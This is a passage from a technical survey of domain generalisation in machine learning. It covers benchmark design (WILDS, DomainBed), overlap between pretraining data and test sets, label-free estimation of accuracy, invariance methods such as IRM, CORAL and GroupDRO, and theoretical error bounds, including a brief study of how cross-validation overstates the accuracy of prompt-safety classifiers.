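| Sentiment (video, sound, text) | 3 datasets | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

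Choosing the best of eight methods after seeing the results overstates the gains. But one method, MOOSA, beat pooled training in all ten comparisons that Dong and colleagues ran across tasks and combinations of inputs, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. It adds training tasks that need no labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from the different inputs. The stronger part of their case is that methods rank differently from one setting to another. MBCD scored highest on kitchen actions with video and motion, but on motor faults it scored below every other method and pooled training.

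### Three datasets from WILDS

The shifts in DomainBed are mostly changes of picture style, and few people need a classifier that learns from photographs and then works on cartoons. Koh and colleagues built WILDS around shifts that users of machine learning do face. Three of its datasets come with metadata of the kind that could link a new domain to old ones:

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Training and test data | Official score |
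|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Land use from satellite images | Year and world region | 11 earlier years; 2 latest years | Accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | Household wealth from satellite images | Country, and urban or rural | 13 countries; 5 other countries | Correlation in the worse of urban and rural areas |
| Amazon | Sentiment of product reviews | Reviewer | One set of reviewers; other reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |

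For FMoW, *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) reports 76,863 training images, 19,915 validation images from the three years between the training and test periods, and 22,108 test images. PovertyMap also sets aside five countries for validation.

The Amazon score is the 10th percentile of the model's accuracies on individual test reviewers. The lowest accuracy would be a poor measure, because a reviewer with few reviews can get a low score by chance. Chance also affects the 10th percentile. If a model were right 74% of the time for every reviewer, and each had written 100 reviews, chance alone would put the 10th percentile near 68%. A gap of six points between this score and the average therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is less reliable for some reviewers than for others.

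Koh and colleagues host a public leaderboard for these tests. A separate website, Wizwand, collects published scores. Its page *Satellite Image Classification on FMoW WILDS* has 11 entries from December 2024, ten of which score between 31.1% and 35.5% in the worst region, with pooled training at 31.3%. The other entry, DFR, retrains only the last layer of a network on a small balanced dataset and scores 42.8%. Crasto and Rolf reached 47.6% with plain pooled training, probably because they started from a stronger network. Such a ranking can therefore compare methods only when they share the same network. For Amazon, the best score on Wizwand's *AMAZON-WILDS* page is 56%. For PovertyMap, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) report a correlation of 0.53 in new countries and 0.72 in the training countries.

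Papers don't always report the official scores. *PGrad* (2023), for example, averages over regions for FMoW and over countries and areas for PovertyMap. These averages hide poor performance in the weakest region or area, which the official scores are meant to show.

FMoW's training data includes all five of its world regions, so the benchmark tests later years and a different mix of regions, but not unseen regions. A model that receives the region as an input can therefore do well by memorising what African images look like, without learning anything that transfers to other regions. To test transfer to an unseen region, a researcher has to remove that region from the training data. PovertyMap is stricter because its test countries are new, although urban and rural areas appear in both its training and test data.

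WILDS also can't show how often domain shift lowers accuracy, because Koh and colleagues only included datasets where accuracy clearly dropped. They excluded others where it didn't, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different places and restaurant and business reviews by different users.

### Test images that the model has met before

Many current models start from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Sketches are common on the web, so leaving the PACS sketches out of the final stage of training doesn't make sketches new to CLIP.

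To check this directly, Teterwak and colleagues took 200 random images from each of seven datasets, searched for the closest match to each image in LAION-400M, a public web collection of similar size, and compared the pairs by eye. They found duplicates for 9% of the PACS images, 8% of Office-Home and 7.5% of DomainNet. They found none for VLCS, Terra Incognita, FMoW or a set of tissue slides, though a sample of 200 could have missed a duplicate rate of about 1%.

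Duplicate images are too few to explain CLIP's results on their own, and its broad familiarity with the styles and class names probably matters more. Without further training, CLIP scored 96.1% on PACS. Training on the other three styles raised this only to 96.2%, so PACS leaves almost no room to measure improvement in models of this kind. On FMoW, further training raised CLIP's score from 19.7% to 48.2%.

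In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to remove what CLIP had learned about DomainNet images by training it to produce the same features for them as for random noise. They also trained it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other knowledge. Its accuracy on DomainNet sketches fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a copy trained only on the captioned images. The loss averaged about 9 points across the six DomainNet styles. Accuracy on 33 other datasets also fell by about 4 points, but the larger drop on DomainNet suggests that a good part of CLIP's score there depends on its having been trained on similar images.

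They also trained CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and tested it on those 33 datasets. Accuracy was lower on datasets further from ImageNet (correlation −0.76), where distance combines how unusual the images are with how unfamiliar the class names are. The correlation was only −0.10 for the image part alone and −0.61 for the text part, so most of this result concerns new classes rather than new domains.

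Pretraining can still help on images that are really new. Teterwak and colleagues reached 54.8% on FMoW by starting from DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million images without captions. This was about 7 points more than with CLIP or with a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet.

### When accuracy at home already gives the ranking

On some benchmarks, when many models are plotted by their accuracy on the training domains and their accuracy on a new domain, the points lie close to a line. Researchers call this accuracy-on-the-line, after a 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues. The models still lose accuracy on the new domain, but the model that is most accurate on the training domains is usually the most accurate on the new one too.

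*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) measures the performance of 44 models that detect diseases in chest X-rays. It uses AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. After a transformation that stretches the scale near its ends, the correlations between AUC on the original hospital data and AUC on three outside collections were 0.80, 0.79 and 0.83.

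On a benchmark like this, a higher score on the new domain is weak evidence that a method handles domain shift better. The method may have produced a better model overall, as using a larger network would. Stronger evidence is a model that falls above the line, meaning it scores higher on the new domain than other models with the same accuracy on the training domain. Few of the comparisons above include this check.

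The pattern does not hold for every shift. On the coloured digits the line slopes downward, because a network that relies more on colour does better in training and worse in the reversed domain. In the census data of Liu and colleagues, accuracy on the home domain predicted accuracy on the new domain well for one shift and badly for another. Accuracy on the pretraining data can also be a poor guide to accuracy on new domains. Teterwak and colleagues compared two sets of pretrained weights for the same network, and the set that was 4 points better on ImageNet was 4 points worse on the DomainBed datasets.

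### When one classifier is right in every domain

In an earlier version of the DomainBed paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) remark that the domain probably carries no information about an image's correct label in any of the datasets except Colored MNIST. For example, a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog have the same label. A single classifier could then be right in every domain, and knowing the domain could not improve its predictions. Domain information might still help a less accurate model, but such a benchmark can't show the main benefit that metadata could have.

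The average over all seven datasets hides the one case where domain information helped, which was Colored MNIST. ARM, a method that summarises a batch of unlabelled images from the test domain and passes the summary to the classifier, had the highest average on that dataset, 56.2% compared with 51.5% for pooled training. It scored 82.0% when the 90% domain was held out. A network that uses only shape can't exceed 75%, so ARM must have inferred how colour related to the label. Like all the other methods, it failed on the domain where that relationship is reversed, and its average over the seven datasets was slightly lower than that of pooled training.

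Some recent benchmarks deliberately remove changes in the label rule. For *Ego4OOD*, Vaseqi and Clark (2026) collected 20,096 clips from cameras that people wore in eight places, including India, Japan and the offices of an American company. An older dataset, Argo1M, uses 60 overlapping verbs as classes, so tearing open a sachet is labelled "tear" in one clip and "open" in another. To avoid this problem, Vaseqi and Clark merged 203 detailed activities into nine broad categories, such as gardening and food preparation. Methods that score about 25% on Argo1M score about 56% on Ego4OOD, where guessing would give 13%.

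That design is sensible for testing whether a model can handle unfamiliar scenes, but unsuitable for testing domain metadata, because it removes much of the annotator disagreement that the metadata could explain. Not all of that disagreement would have been useful, though. If annotators everywhere choose at random between "tear" and "open", the inconsistency is noise, and knowing the country helps only if the habit differs between countries. Some useful information also remains after the cleaning. The Indian clips contain an unusually large share of food preparation, and a model could use this pattern to make better guesses about unclear clips.

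In the 2021 version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge the wider limitation that the standard framework of domain generalisation ignores information such as place, time and annotations, which often shows how tasks are related.

### An example from prompt security

Ordinary cross-validation can hide a failure on new domains almost completely. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested classifiers that screen prompts to language models for malicious content. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, with each dataset treated as a domain. A simple classifier took the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B as input.

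| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Cross-validation with all datasets mixed | 0.996 |
| Separate test prompts from datasets used in training | 0.997 |
| Whole dataset held out | 0.912 |

Given one malicious and one harmless prompt, the classifier rated the harmless one as more likely to be malicious 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time when whole datasets were held out. Across four language models, AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower with datasets held out than in cross-validation. The held-out figure could slightly understate performance because it pools the outputs of separately trained classifiers, whose scales may differ.

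One cause is that six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier can label these prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from, and Fomin could identify the source of a prompt with 96.6% accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because five datasets with a more even mix still had an average gap in accuracy of 12.5 points.

### Predicting accuracy without labels from the new domain

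All these tests require labels from the domain used as the new one. A developer about to use a model on a new domain doesn't have labels from it, so several groups have looked for ways to estimate performance without them.

STAMP, the method of Mahbub and Biswas, uses no data from the new domain at all. In its medical version it compares a model's outputs for two X-rays of the same patient with its outputs for X-rays of two different patients:

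$$\text{STAMP}=1-\frac{\text{mean squared difference in output, same patient}}{\text{mean squared difference in output, different patients}}$$

A score near 1 means the model's output depends on the patient and hardly on how or when the image was taken. A score of 0 means the outputs for two images of the same patient differ as much as the outputs for images of two different patients. The hope is that if imaging conditions have little effect on the output at one hospital, they will also have little effect at the next.

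Mahbub and Biswas ranked their 44 models by this score and compared the ranking with AUC on four outside collections. The rank correlation was between 0.84 and 0.86 on three of them. On the fourth, which covers only pneumonia, it was 0.31, but rose to 0.66 when they computed the score from the pneumonia output alone.

These correlations are high, but STAMP is not much more useful than AUC on the original hospital data, which predicted the results at least as closely on the three collections where STAMP worked well. STAMP did add some information, since it correlated moderately (0.41 to 0.51) with how far each model lay above or below the line. Part of its success may also reflect a difference between two types of model. Networks with full supervised training all scored higher than those with only a final layer fitted to X-rays. If the second type also does worse elsewhere, that difference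 alone would produce a sizeable correlation.

STAMP uses only the original data, so it gives each model one score for all new domains. Developers can use the score to help choose between models, but they can't use it to predict that one hospital will be harder than another. That requires at least some inputs from the new domain. Vaseqi and Clark measure how different the clips from each place are from those of the other places, and report lower accuracy where the distance is greater. However, six of their eight places have nearly the same distance, so the measure mainly separates India and the company offices from the rest.

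*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents FRAP, which estimates a model's accuracy on a new domain from unlabelled images. FRAP rescales CLIP's confidence to match that of the model under test, then mixes the two models' predictions, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. The accuracy estimate is the share of images on which the tested model's prediction agrees closely enough with the mixture, using a threshold set on labelled data from the original domain.

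Over 18 test sets, the estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the next best method. An error of that size is acceptable for detecting that a model has collapsed, but far too large for choosing between methods that differ by a point or two. The second opinion is also only as reliable as CLIP is on the subject, and CLIP is weak on satellite images.

Both STAMP and FRAP assume that the label rule stays the same. Neither can detect posterior drift, because it can't be seen in the inputs alone. If two annotators label the same sentences, an estimate of the model's accuracy based only on the sentences will be the same for both annotators, however much they disagree.

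## Training one model to ignore domain differences

Most methods for domain generalisation train one model to treat all the training domains alike, in the hope that whatever holds in all of them will also hold in a new one. Some make the model's internal features similar across domains. Others learn a prediction rule that is optimal in every domain, or minimise the loss in the domain where it is highest. In DomainBed, most such methods did no better than ordinary training on the pooled data.

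In the formulas below, Φ is the part of a network that turns an input into features, w is the classifier that turns the features into a prediction, and L_i is the average loss in training domain i.

### Matching the features

CORAL compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how closely each pair of features varies together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, add the difference between the matrices of two domains to the ordinary classification loss:

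$$L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_1-C_2\rVert_F^2$$

Here C_1 and C_2 are the two matrices, d is the number of features, and the last factor is the sum of the squared differences between the matrices' entries. The coefficient λ weights the penalty. The penalty isn't enough on its own, because a network could reduce it to zero by giving every input the same features.

Sun and Saenko designed this penalty for domain adaptation, where the second domain is the unlabelled target. They tested it on photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three domains. Across the six source-target pairs, the network's accuracy on the target averaged 72.1% with the penalty and 70.1% without it. In domain generalisation the target is unknown, so developers apply the penalty to pairs of training domains instead. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges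 that two sets of features can have the same covariances and still differ in other ways.

Domain-adversarial training can detect more kinds of difference. The method, from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), adds a second classifier D that tries to tell from the features which domain an input came from:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \max_{D}\ \Big[L_{\text{class}}(\Phi,w)-\lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}(\Phi,D)\Big]$$

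With several labelled training domains, one training step goes like this:

1. Take some examples from each domain and compute their features.
2. Predict their labels from the features and compute the classification loss.
3. Predict their domains from the same features and compute the domain loss.
4. Update each classifier to reduce its own loss.
5. Update the feature layers to reduce the classification loss and increase the domain loss.

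Training gradually removes whatever identifies the domain from the feature layers. This is the intended effect when hospitals differ in how they stain their slides. But if one hospital sees more tumours than another, signs of a tumour also help identify the hospital, so training weakens those signs in the features too.

The theoretical case for matching features is a bound on the error in a new domain. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, it is:

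$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}\ \le\ \text{error}_{\text{train}}+\text{distance between the domains' features}+e_{\text{joint}}$$

The last term, e_joint, is the lowest total error that any single classifier can reach on the two domains. Matching the features reduces the distance, but Arjovsky and colleagues point out that e_joint also depends on the features, although people often treat it as a constant.

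*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which matching raises e_joint from 0 to 1. The first domain's inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those in the upper half have label 1. The second domain's inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those in the lower half have label 1. The rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is always right in both domains. Adding 1 to the first domain's inputs and subtracting 1 from the second's matches the domains perfectly, because both are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. But every point now has opposite labels in the two domains, so any classifier's two error rates add up to 100%.

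In domain adaptation, a network could make this mistake unnoticed because the target domain has no labels. When both domains have labels, the mistake would raise the classification loss.

### One rule that is best in every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) allows the distribution of the features to differ between domains. It requires instead that a single classifier on top of the features is the best possible one in each training domain:

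$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_i L_i(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}L_i(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } i$$

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome Y and two inputs. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it:

$$Y=X_1+\text{noise of variance }\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad X_2=Y+\text{noise of variance }1$$

The variance σ² is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The best linear predictions, and the errors that follow from these equations, are:

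| | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights on X₁ and X₂ together | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |
| Mean squared error with both | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Best weight on X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared error with X₁ alone | 10 | 20 |

The best weights for X₁ and X₂ together differ between the domains, so a model that uses both inputs violates IRM's constraint. The best weight for X₁ alone is the same in both domains, so IRM keeps X₁ and discards X₂.

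Finding the best classifier for each domain at every step would be slow. The practical version therefore lets Φ produce the prediction itself and multiplies its output by a number w that stays at 1:

$$\sum_i\left[L_i(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial L_i(w\cdot\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

A training step has four parts:

1. Compute the average loss in each training domain.
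2. For each domain, compute how fast the loss would change if all the outputs were scaled up slightly.
3. Square these slopes, multiply them by λ and add them to the losses.
4. Update the network to reduce the total.

A slope of zero means no rescaling of the outputs would lower the loss in that domain. Suppose a network assigns label 1 to red images with 85% confidence, and the label is correct for 80% of them in one domain and 90% in the other. The network is overconfident in the first domain and underconfident in the second, so both slopes add to the penalty. It can avoid the penalty by relying on a feature that predicts the label with the same accuracy in both domains.

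On the coloured digits, this raised accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9% in the reversed domain but lowered it from 87.4% to 70.8% in the training domains.

V-REx replaces the slopes with a simpler penalty, the variance of the losses across domains. Its objective, as given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is:

$$\sum_i L_i+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_N)$$

Suppose one rule has error rates of 20% and 10% in two training domains, and another has 25% in both. With the error rate as the loss, the first rule scores 0.30 + 0.0025β and the second 0.50, so V-REx selects the second once β exceeds 80. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) reports that V-REx's creators argue it copes with covariate shift in cases where IRM easily fails. But equal losses are not a sensible goal when the labels in one domain are noisier. Even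 a perfect rule then has a higher loss in that domain, and V-REx may equalise the losses by making worse predictions in the easier one.

### The loss in the worst domain

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, doesn't require anything to be equal across domains. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the highest of the domain losses:

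$$\min_{f}\ \max_i\ L_i(f)$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each domain. At each step it computes the average loss in every domain, increases the weights of those with high losses, and updates the network to reduce the weighted total. The network loses some accuracy in the easier domains, because their losses don't affect the highest domain loss as long as they stay below it.

Of the two rules in the V-REx example, GroupDRO would choose the one with error rates of 20% and 10%, because its worst error is lower. GroupDRO keeps a feature whose link to the label varies between domains if that feature helps in the worst training domain. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, a solution to this kind of worst-case problem is also a candidate solution to pooled training with different weights on the domains. GroupDRO therefore protects against a change in the mix of training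 domains, but a new domain in which a correlation reverses lies outside any such mix.

### What an invariant model gives up

In the example above, IRM discards X₂ because its link to the outcome varies slightly between domains, even though X₂ is very informative. A model trained on equal amounts of pooled data from both domains gives X₂ a weight of about 0.94. In a new domain where σ² is 15, the pooled model has a mean squared error of 0.94, compared with 15 for the invariant model. The noise in X₂ would have to become 17 times as large before the invariant model did better.

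Yao and colleagues make this argument for real domains, which often have strong correlations that a model specialised to the domain could use, even though they don't hold everywhere. In their test on protein binding, IRM scored 52.7% and pooled training scored 74.1%.

Under posterior drift, no single model can be right in every domain. Training for invariance may reduce accuracy further, because the model also drops features that would have been useful on average.

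### When label frequencies differ

Suppose 50% of tissue slides at hospital A, a general hospital, show a tumour, compared with 90% at hospital B, a cancer centre. Tumours look the same at both hospitals, so one classifier could label every slide correctly.

Now match the features perfectly. The classifier sees the same distribution of features in both hospitals, so it must mark the same share of slides as tumours in each. The fewest errors it can make per 100 slides are:

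| Slides marked as tumours in each hospital | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 70 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 90 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The total number of errors can't fall below 40, the difference between the two tumour counts. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same frequencies as an example and state that accuracy in the second domain would be at most 20%. That limit is too low, because a classifier that is perfect in A can still label 60 of the 100 slides in B correctly.

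Zhao and colleagues prove a general version for two labels that also covers imperfect matches. Let d_Y be the distance between the label frequencies of domains S and T, and d_Z the distance between their feature distributions. If d_Y is at least as large as d_Z, then:

$$\text{error}_S+\text{error}_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,(d_Y-d_Z)^2$$

Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For the two hospitals, d_Y is 0.38, so with perfectly matched features the bound gives a total error of at least 0.07. The true minimum in this example is 0.40, well above the bound, and Zhao and colleagues note that their bound isn't always tight. The theorem still shows that better matching raises the minimum error as long as the label frequencies differ.

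CORAL has the same problem in a milder form. A feature equal to 1 for a tumour and 0 otherwise is ideal for classification, but CORAL penalises it because its variance is 0.25 in hospital A and 0.09 in hospital B. With a small λ, the penalty can be small enough for the network to keep the feature. This may be why CORAL still does relatively well in benchmarks.

In domain adaptation, the harm can go unnoticed during training. Zhao and colleagues used domain-adversarial training to transfer digit classifiers between three collections with different digit frequencies. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This pattern is consistent with the theorem, but the experiment doesn't isolate label frequencies from the other differences between the collections. In domain generalisation, the matched domains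 all have labels, so at least some of the harm appears as a higher training loss.

One remedy is to match the features separately for each label, tumours with tumours and healthy tissue with healthy tissue. This removes the problem in the hospital example. Arjovsky and colleagues show that matching by label can still fail when the mix within a label changes, for instance if one hospital sees more of a certain type of tumour. The features of tumour slides then differ between the hospitals even though the same classifier is right in both.

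### Too few training domains

IRM rejects a feature only if its link to the label varies between the training domains. With few domains, a combination of unstable features can appear stable by coincidence. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how easily this happens.

In a small case of their model, the label is +1 or −1, and each feature equals the label times some strength, plus noise of variance 1. One feature is stable, with strength 1 in every domain. Two unstable features, A and B, have strengths of 1.5 and 0.5 in the first training domain, and 0.5 and 1.5 in the second. The sum of A and B has a constant link to the label, because their strengths add up to 2 in both domains. A model that uses the stable feature and this sum therefore satisfies the IRM constraint. In the last column, A and B have strengths of −1.5 and −0.5.

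| Model | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Reversed domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Stable feature and the sum of A and B | 96% | 96% | 28% |

The second model has the lower training loss, so IRM selects it. A linear model trained on pooled data, with equal amounts from the two domains, would learn the same rule, so the constraint achieves nothing here. A third training domain where A and B both had strength 1.5 would expose the coincidence.

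For linear models of this kind, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM recovers the stable features if the number of training domains exceeds the number of unstable features, barring coincidences. With fewer domains, the best solution to the IRM problem always uses unstable features. The coloured digits meet this condition, with two training domains and one unstable feature, colour. PACS surely doesn't, since it has only three training domains and photographs and sketches differ in more than two ways.

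"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" gives a more pessimistic result for non-linear networks than for linear ones. It constructs a network that ignores the unstable features for inputs close to those of the training domains and uses them for all other inputs. The network behaves like the ideal invariant model on almost all the training data, so its IRM penalty is close to zero. In a new domain that is far enough from the training domains, the network behaves like a model trained on the pooled data for almost every input. If the unstable correlations reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong more than 97% of the time. Similar constructions exist for V-REx and several other variants of IRM.

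The theorem proves that such a network exists and incurs almost no penalty, but not that ordinary training would find one. The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on the coloured digits did not behave this way, since they reached 66.9% accuracy in the reversed domain.

### Penalties that are hard to optimise

Even when the ideal solution to one of these problems would generalise well, training may not reach it. The IRM penalty is non-convex, so training can reach different solutions depending on the starting weights. One solution is a model that outputs zero for every input, since rescaling zero changes nothing. Only the ordinary loss term steers training away from it. A large λ therefore risks producing a useless model, while a small λ may leave the misleading feature in place. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the best weight on X₂ moves only from 0.91 to 0.95, and the penalty for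 that small change must outweigh the increase in error from dropping X₂, which makes the error more than ten times higher.

Adversarial training can also be unstable, because the feature layers and the domain classifier have opposing training objectives. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, reports that instability can arise when an unusual example produces a very large gradient in the domain classifier. Capping the size of the gradient is one remedy.

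A large network can also make a constraint ineffective by memorising the training data. Sagawa and colleagues showed this for GroupDRO on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair, and the four groups combined hair colour with gender. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images. With standard settings, pooled training and GroupDRO both classified almost every training image correctly in every group, so GroupDRO had little error left to reduce. On new images, both had 41.1% accuracy in the worst group.

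Stopping training early prevented the network from memorising the images, and GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy then rose to 88.3%. With pooled training, early stopping lowered worst-group accuracy to 25.0%, so it only helped in combination with GroupDRO. The formulas for IRM and V-REx imply that these methods also lose their effect when the network memorises its training data. If the loss is close to zero in every training domain, the slopes that IRM penalises and the variance that V-REx penalises are also close to zero, whatever features the network uses.

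### When invariance is worth the cost

An invariant model is the safest choice when a correlation may change without limit and nothing at test time would reveal the change. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a domain where someone sets X₂ to a million regardless of Y. A model that gives X₂ a weight of 0.94 is wrong by almost a million, while a model that uses only X₁ is unaffected. If new domains can include any such intervention on the inputs, the model that uses only X₁ is the only linear model with a bounded error. A medical model that relies on treatment records, which are an effect of the diagnosis, might have a mild version of this problem when a hospital changes its treatment policy.

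How common reversed domains must be for a model to do better by following shape than colour depends on how it is scored. Suppose some new domains resemble the reversed domain of the coloured digits, and the rest are split equally between the two training domains they resemble. Following shape then gives a higher average accuracy than following colour only if more than 13% of new domains are reversed. If the score is accuracy on the worst domain, following shape is better even if only one new domain is reversed.

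The stable features must also carry enough information to be useful, and the training domains must vary enough to reveal which features are unstable. When developers already know which feature is misleading, they can group the training data by it, which makes the problem much easier. The clearest successes come from this setting. Besides CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues used Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The table gives each method's result with the training settings that were best for its worst group:

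| Dataset | Pooled: average | Pooled: worst group | GroupDRO: average | GroupDRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

GroupDRO raised accuracy in the worst group by 12 to 47 points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. For many uses, the gain matters far more than the loss. But every test group also appeared in the training data, so these results apply to subpopulation shift and don't show that GroupDRO helps in a new domain.

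Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume only that some model in the class under consideration has an acceptable error, say below 30%, in every domain. Their learner picks the model whose highest error across the training domains is lowest. They prove that the number of training domains it needs to get an acceptable error in almost every new domain from the same population as the training domains is within logarithmic factors of the smallest possible.

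Researchers were also still revising IRM in 2025, for example in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* and *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*. The second paper describes ZIN, an earlier variant that uses auxiliary information about each example to learn how to divide the training data into domains. Such information can therefore help to find an invariant model, as well as to adapt a model to its domain.

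The assumption that one model can be acceptable in every domain is reasonable for photographs of animals, but it can fail when the domains are different annotators. If two annotators disagree about 40% of the sentences, any model given only the sentence must be wrong at least 20% of the time for at least one of them, no matter how many domains it was trained on.

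## What theory says about unseen domains and the value of domain information

Each theory of domain generalisation rests on an assumption about how a new domain relates to the training domains, and its guarantees follow from that assumption. Some theories bound the error in one particular new domain, while others address how many training domains a learner needs or how far metadata can reduce the error.

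### A limit on the error in one new domain

The bound that motivates feature matching comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a task with two labels and a classifier h, its full form apart from sampling error is:

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(h)\ \le\ \text{error}_{\text{train}}(h)+\tfrac12 d+e_{\text{joint}}$$

The first term is the error of h in the training domain, which a developer can measure. The last, e_joint, is again the lowest total error of a single classifier on the two domains, here one from a chosen class. The distance d compares how often two classifiers from the class disagree in each domain, and takes the pair for which the difference is greatest:

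$$d=2\max_{h,h'}\Big|P_{\text{train}}\big(h(x)\neq h'(x)\big)-P_{\text{new}}\big(h(x)\neq h'(x)\big)\Big|$$

The proof takes three steps. Let g be the classifier with the lowest total error on the two domains.

1. In the new domain, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h disagrees with g.
2. By the definition of d, h and g disagree in the new domain at most d/2 more often than in the training domain.
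3. In the training domain, h and g disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their training errors.

Adding these up gives the training error of h, half the distance, and the errors of g in both domains, which together are e_joint.

Estimating d requires only unlabelled inputs. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell which of the two domains an input came from. If it is right 75% of the time on equal numbers of inputs from each, d/2 is at least 0.5, so the bound is no lower than the error from guessing. A network can surely tell photographs from sketches more reliably than that, so the bound is useless for datasets like PACS, even though pooled training does well on them.

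The distance is more useful for comparing training domains. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, with clothing as the new domain. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound guaranteed nothing. But training on domains farther from clothing led to higher errors on clothing reviews.

The other weak point is e_joint, which nobody can estimate without labels from the new domain. Suppose two groups of annotators label the same sentences as offensive or not. The groups' usual labels agree on 60% of the sentences and are opposite on the other 40%, and annotators depart from their group's usual label 10% of the time. Because the sentences are the same, d is zero. A good classifier trained on the first group has an error of 10% there. Any classifier's error rates in the two groups add up to at least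 20% on the agreed sentences and exactly 100% on the disputed ones, so e_joint is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 62% in the second group, while the actual error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%.

A large e_joint can also occur without any posterior drift. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 99. The training domain contains the odd numbers, all labelled 0, and the new domain contains the even numbers, all labelled 1. The learner considers only threshold rules, which give label 1 to every number below some cut-off and label 0 to the rest.

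No number has different labels in the two domains, so this counts as covariate shift. Any interval contains almost equal numbers of odd and even values, so d/2 is only 0.02. But a threshold rule that labels every odd number correctly mislabels at least 49 of the 50 even ones. Here e_joint is 0.98, and the bound allows an error of 100%.

*Impossibility Theorems* proves that this problem affects every learner without labels from the new domain, however it uses unlabelled inputs. Neither a small distance nor a small e_joint guarantees success, even under covariate shift. The paper also warns against reweighting the training examples to resemble the new domain's inputs. It describes two tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, where reweighting greatly lowers the error in one and greatly raises it in the other.

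With several training domains, a learner can give more weight to some than to others. Ben-David and colleagues extend their bound to this case by comparing the new domain with the weighted mixture of the training domains. Favouring the closest domains can reduce the distance, but it increases the sampling error, which is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\sum_j \frac{\alpha_j^2}{\beta_j}}$$

where α_j is the weight of domain j and β_j is its share of the training examples. With four domains of equal size, this factor is 1 for equal weights and 2 if all the weight goes to one domain. Doubling the sampling error is equivalent to throwing away three quarters of the data, so relying on a single domain pays only if the others are considerably less similar to the new one.

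Weighting can also combine classifiers that are already trained. Ben-David and colleagues describe a result by Mansour and colleagues for a new domain that is close to a mixture of the training domains. If each training domain has its own classifier with low error, a suitably weighted combination of the classifiers' predictions has low error in the new domain.

### A guarantee without the training error

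Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes one term from this kind of bound. The shift multiaccuracy error of a predictor h is

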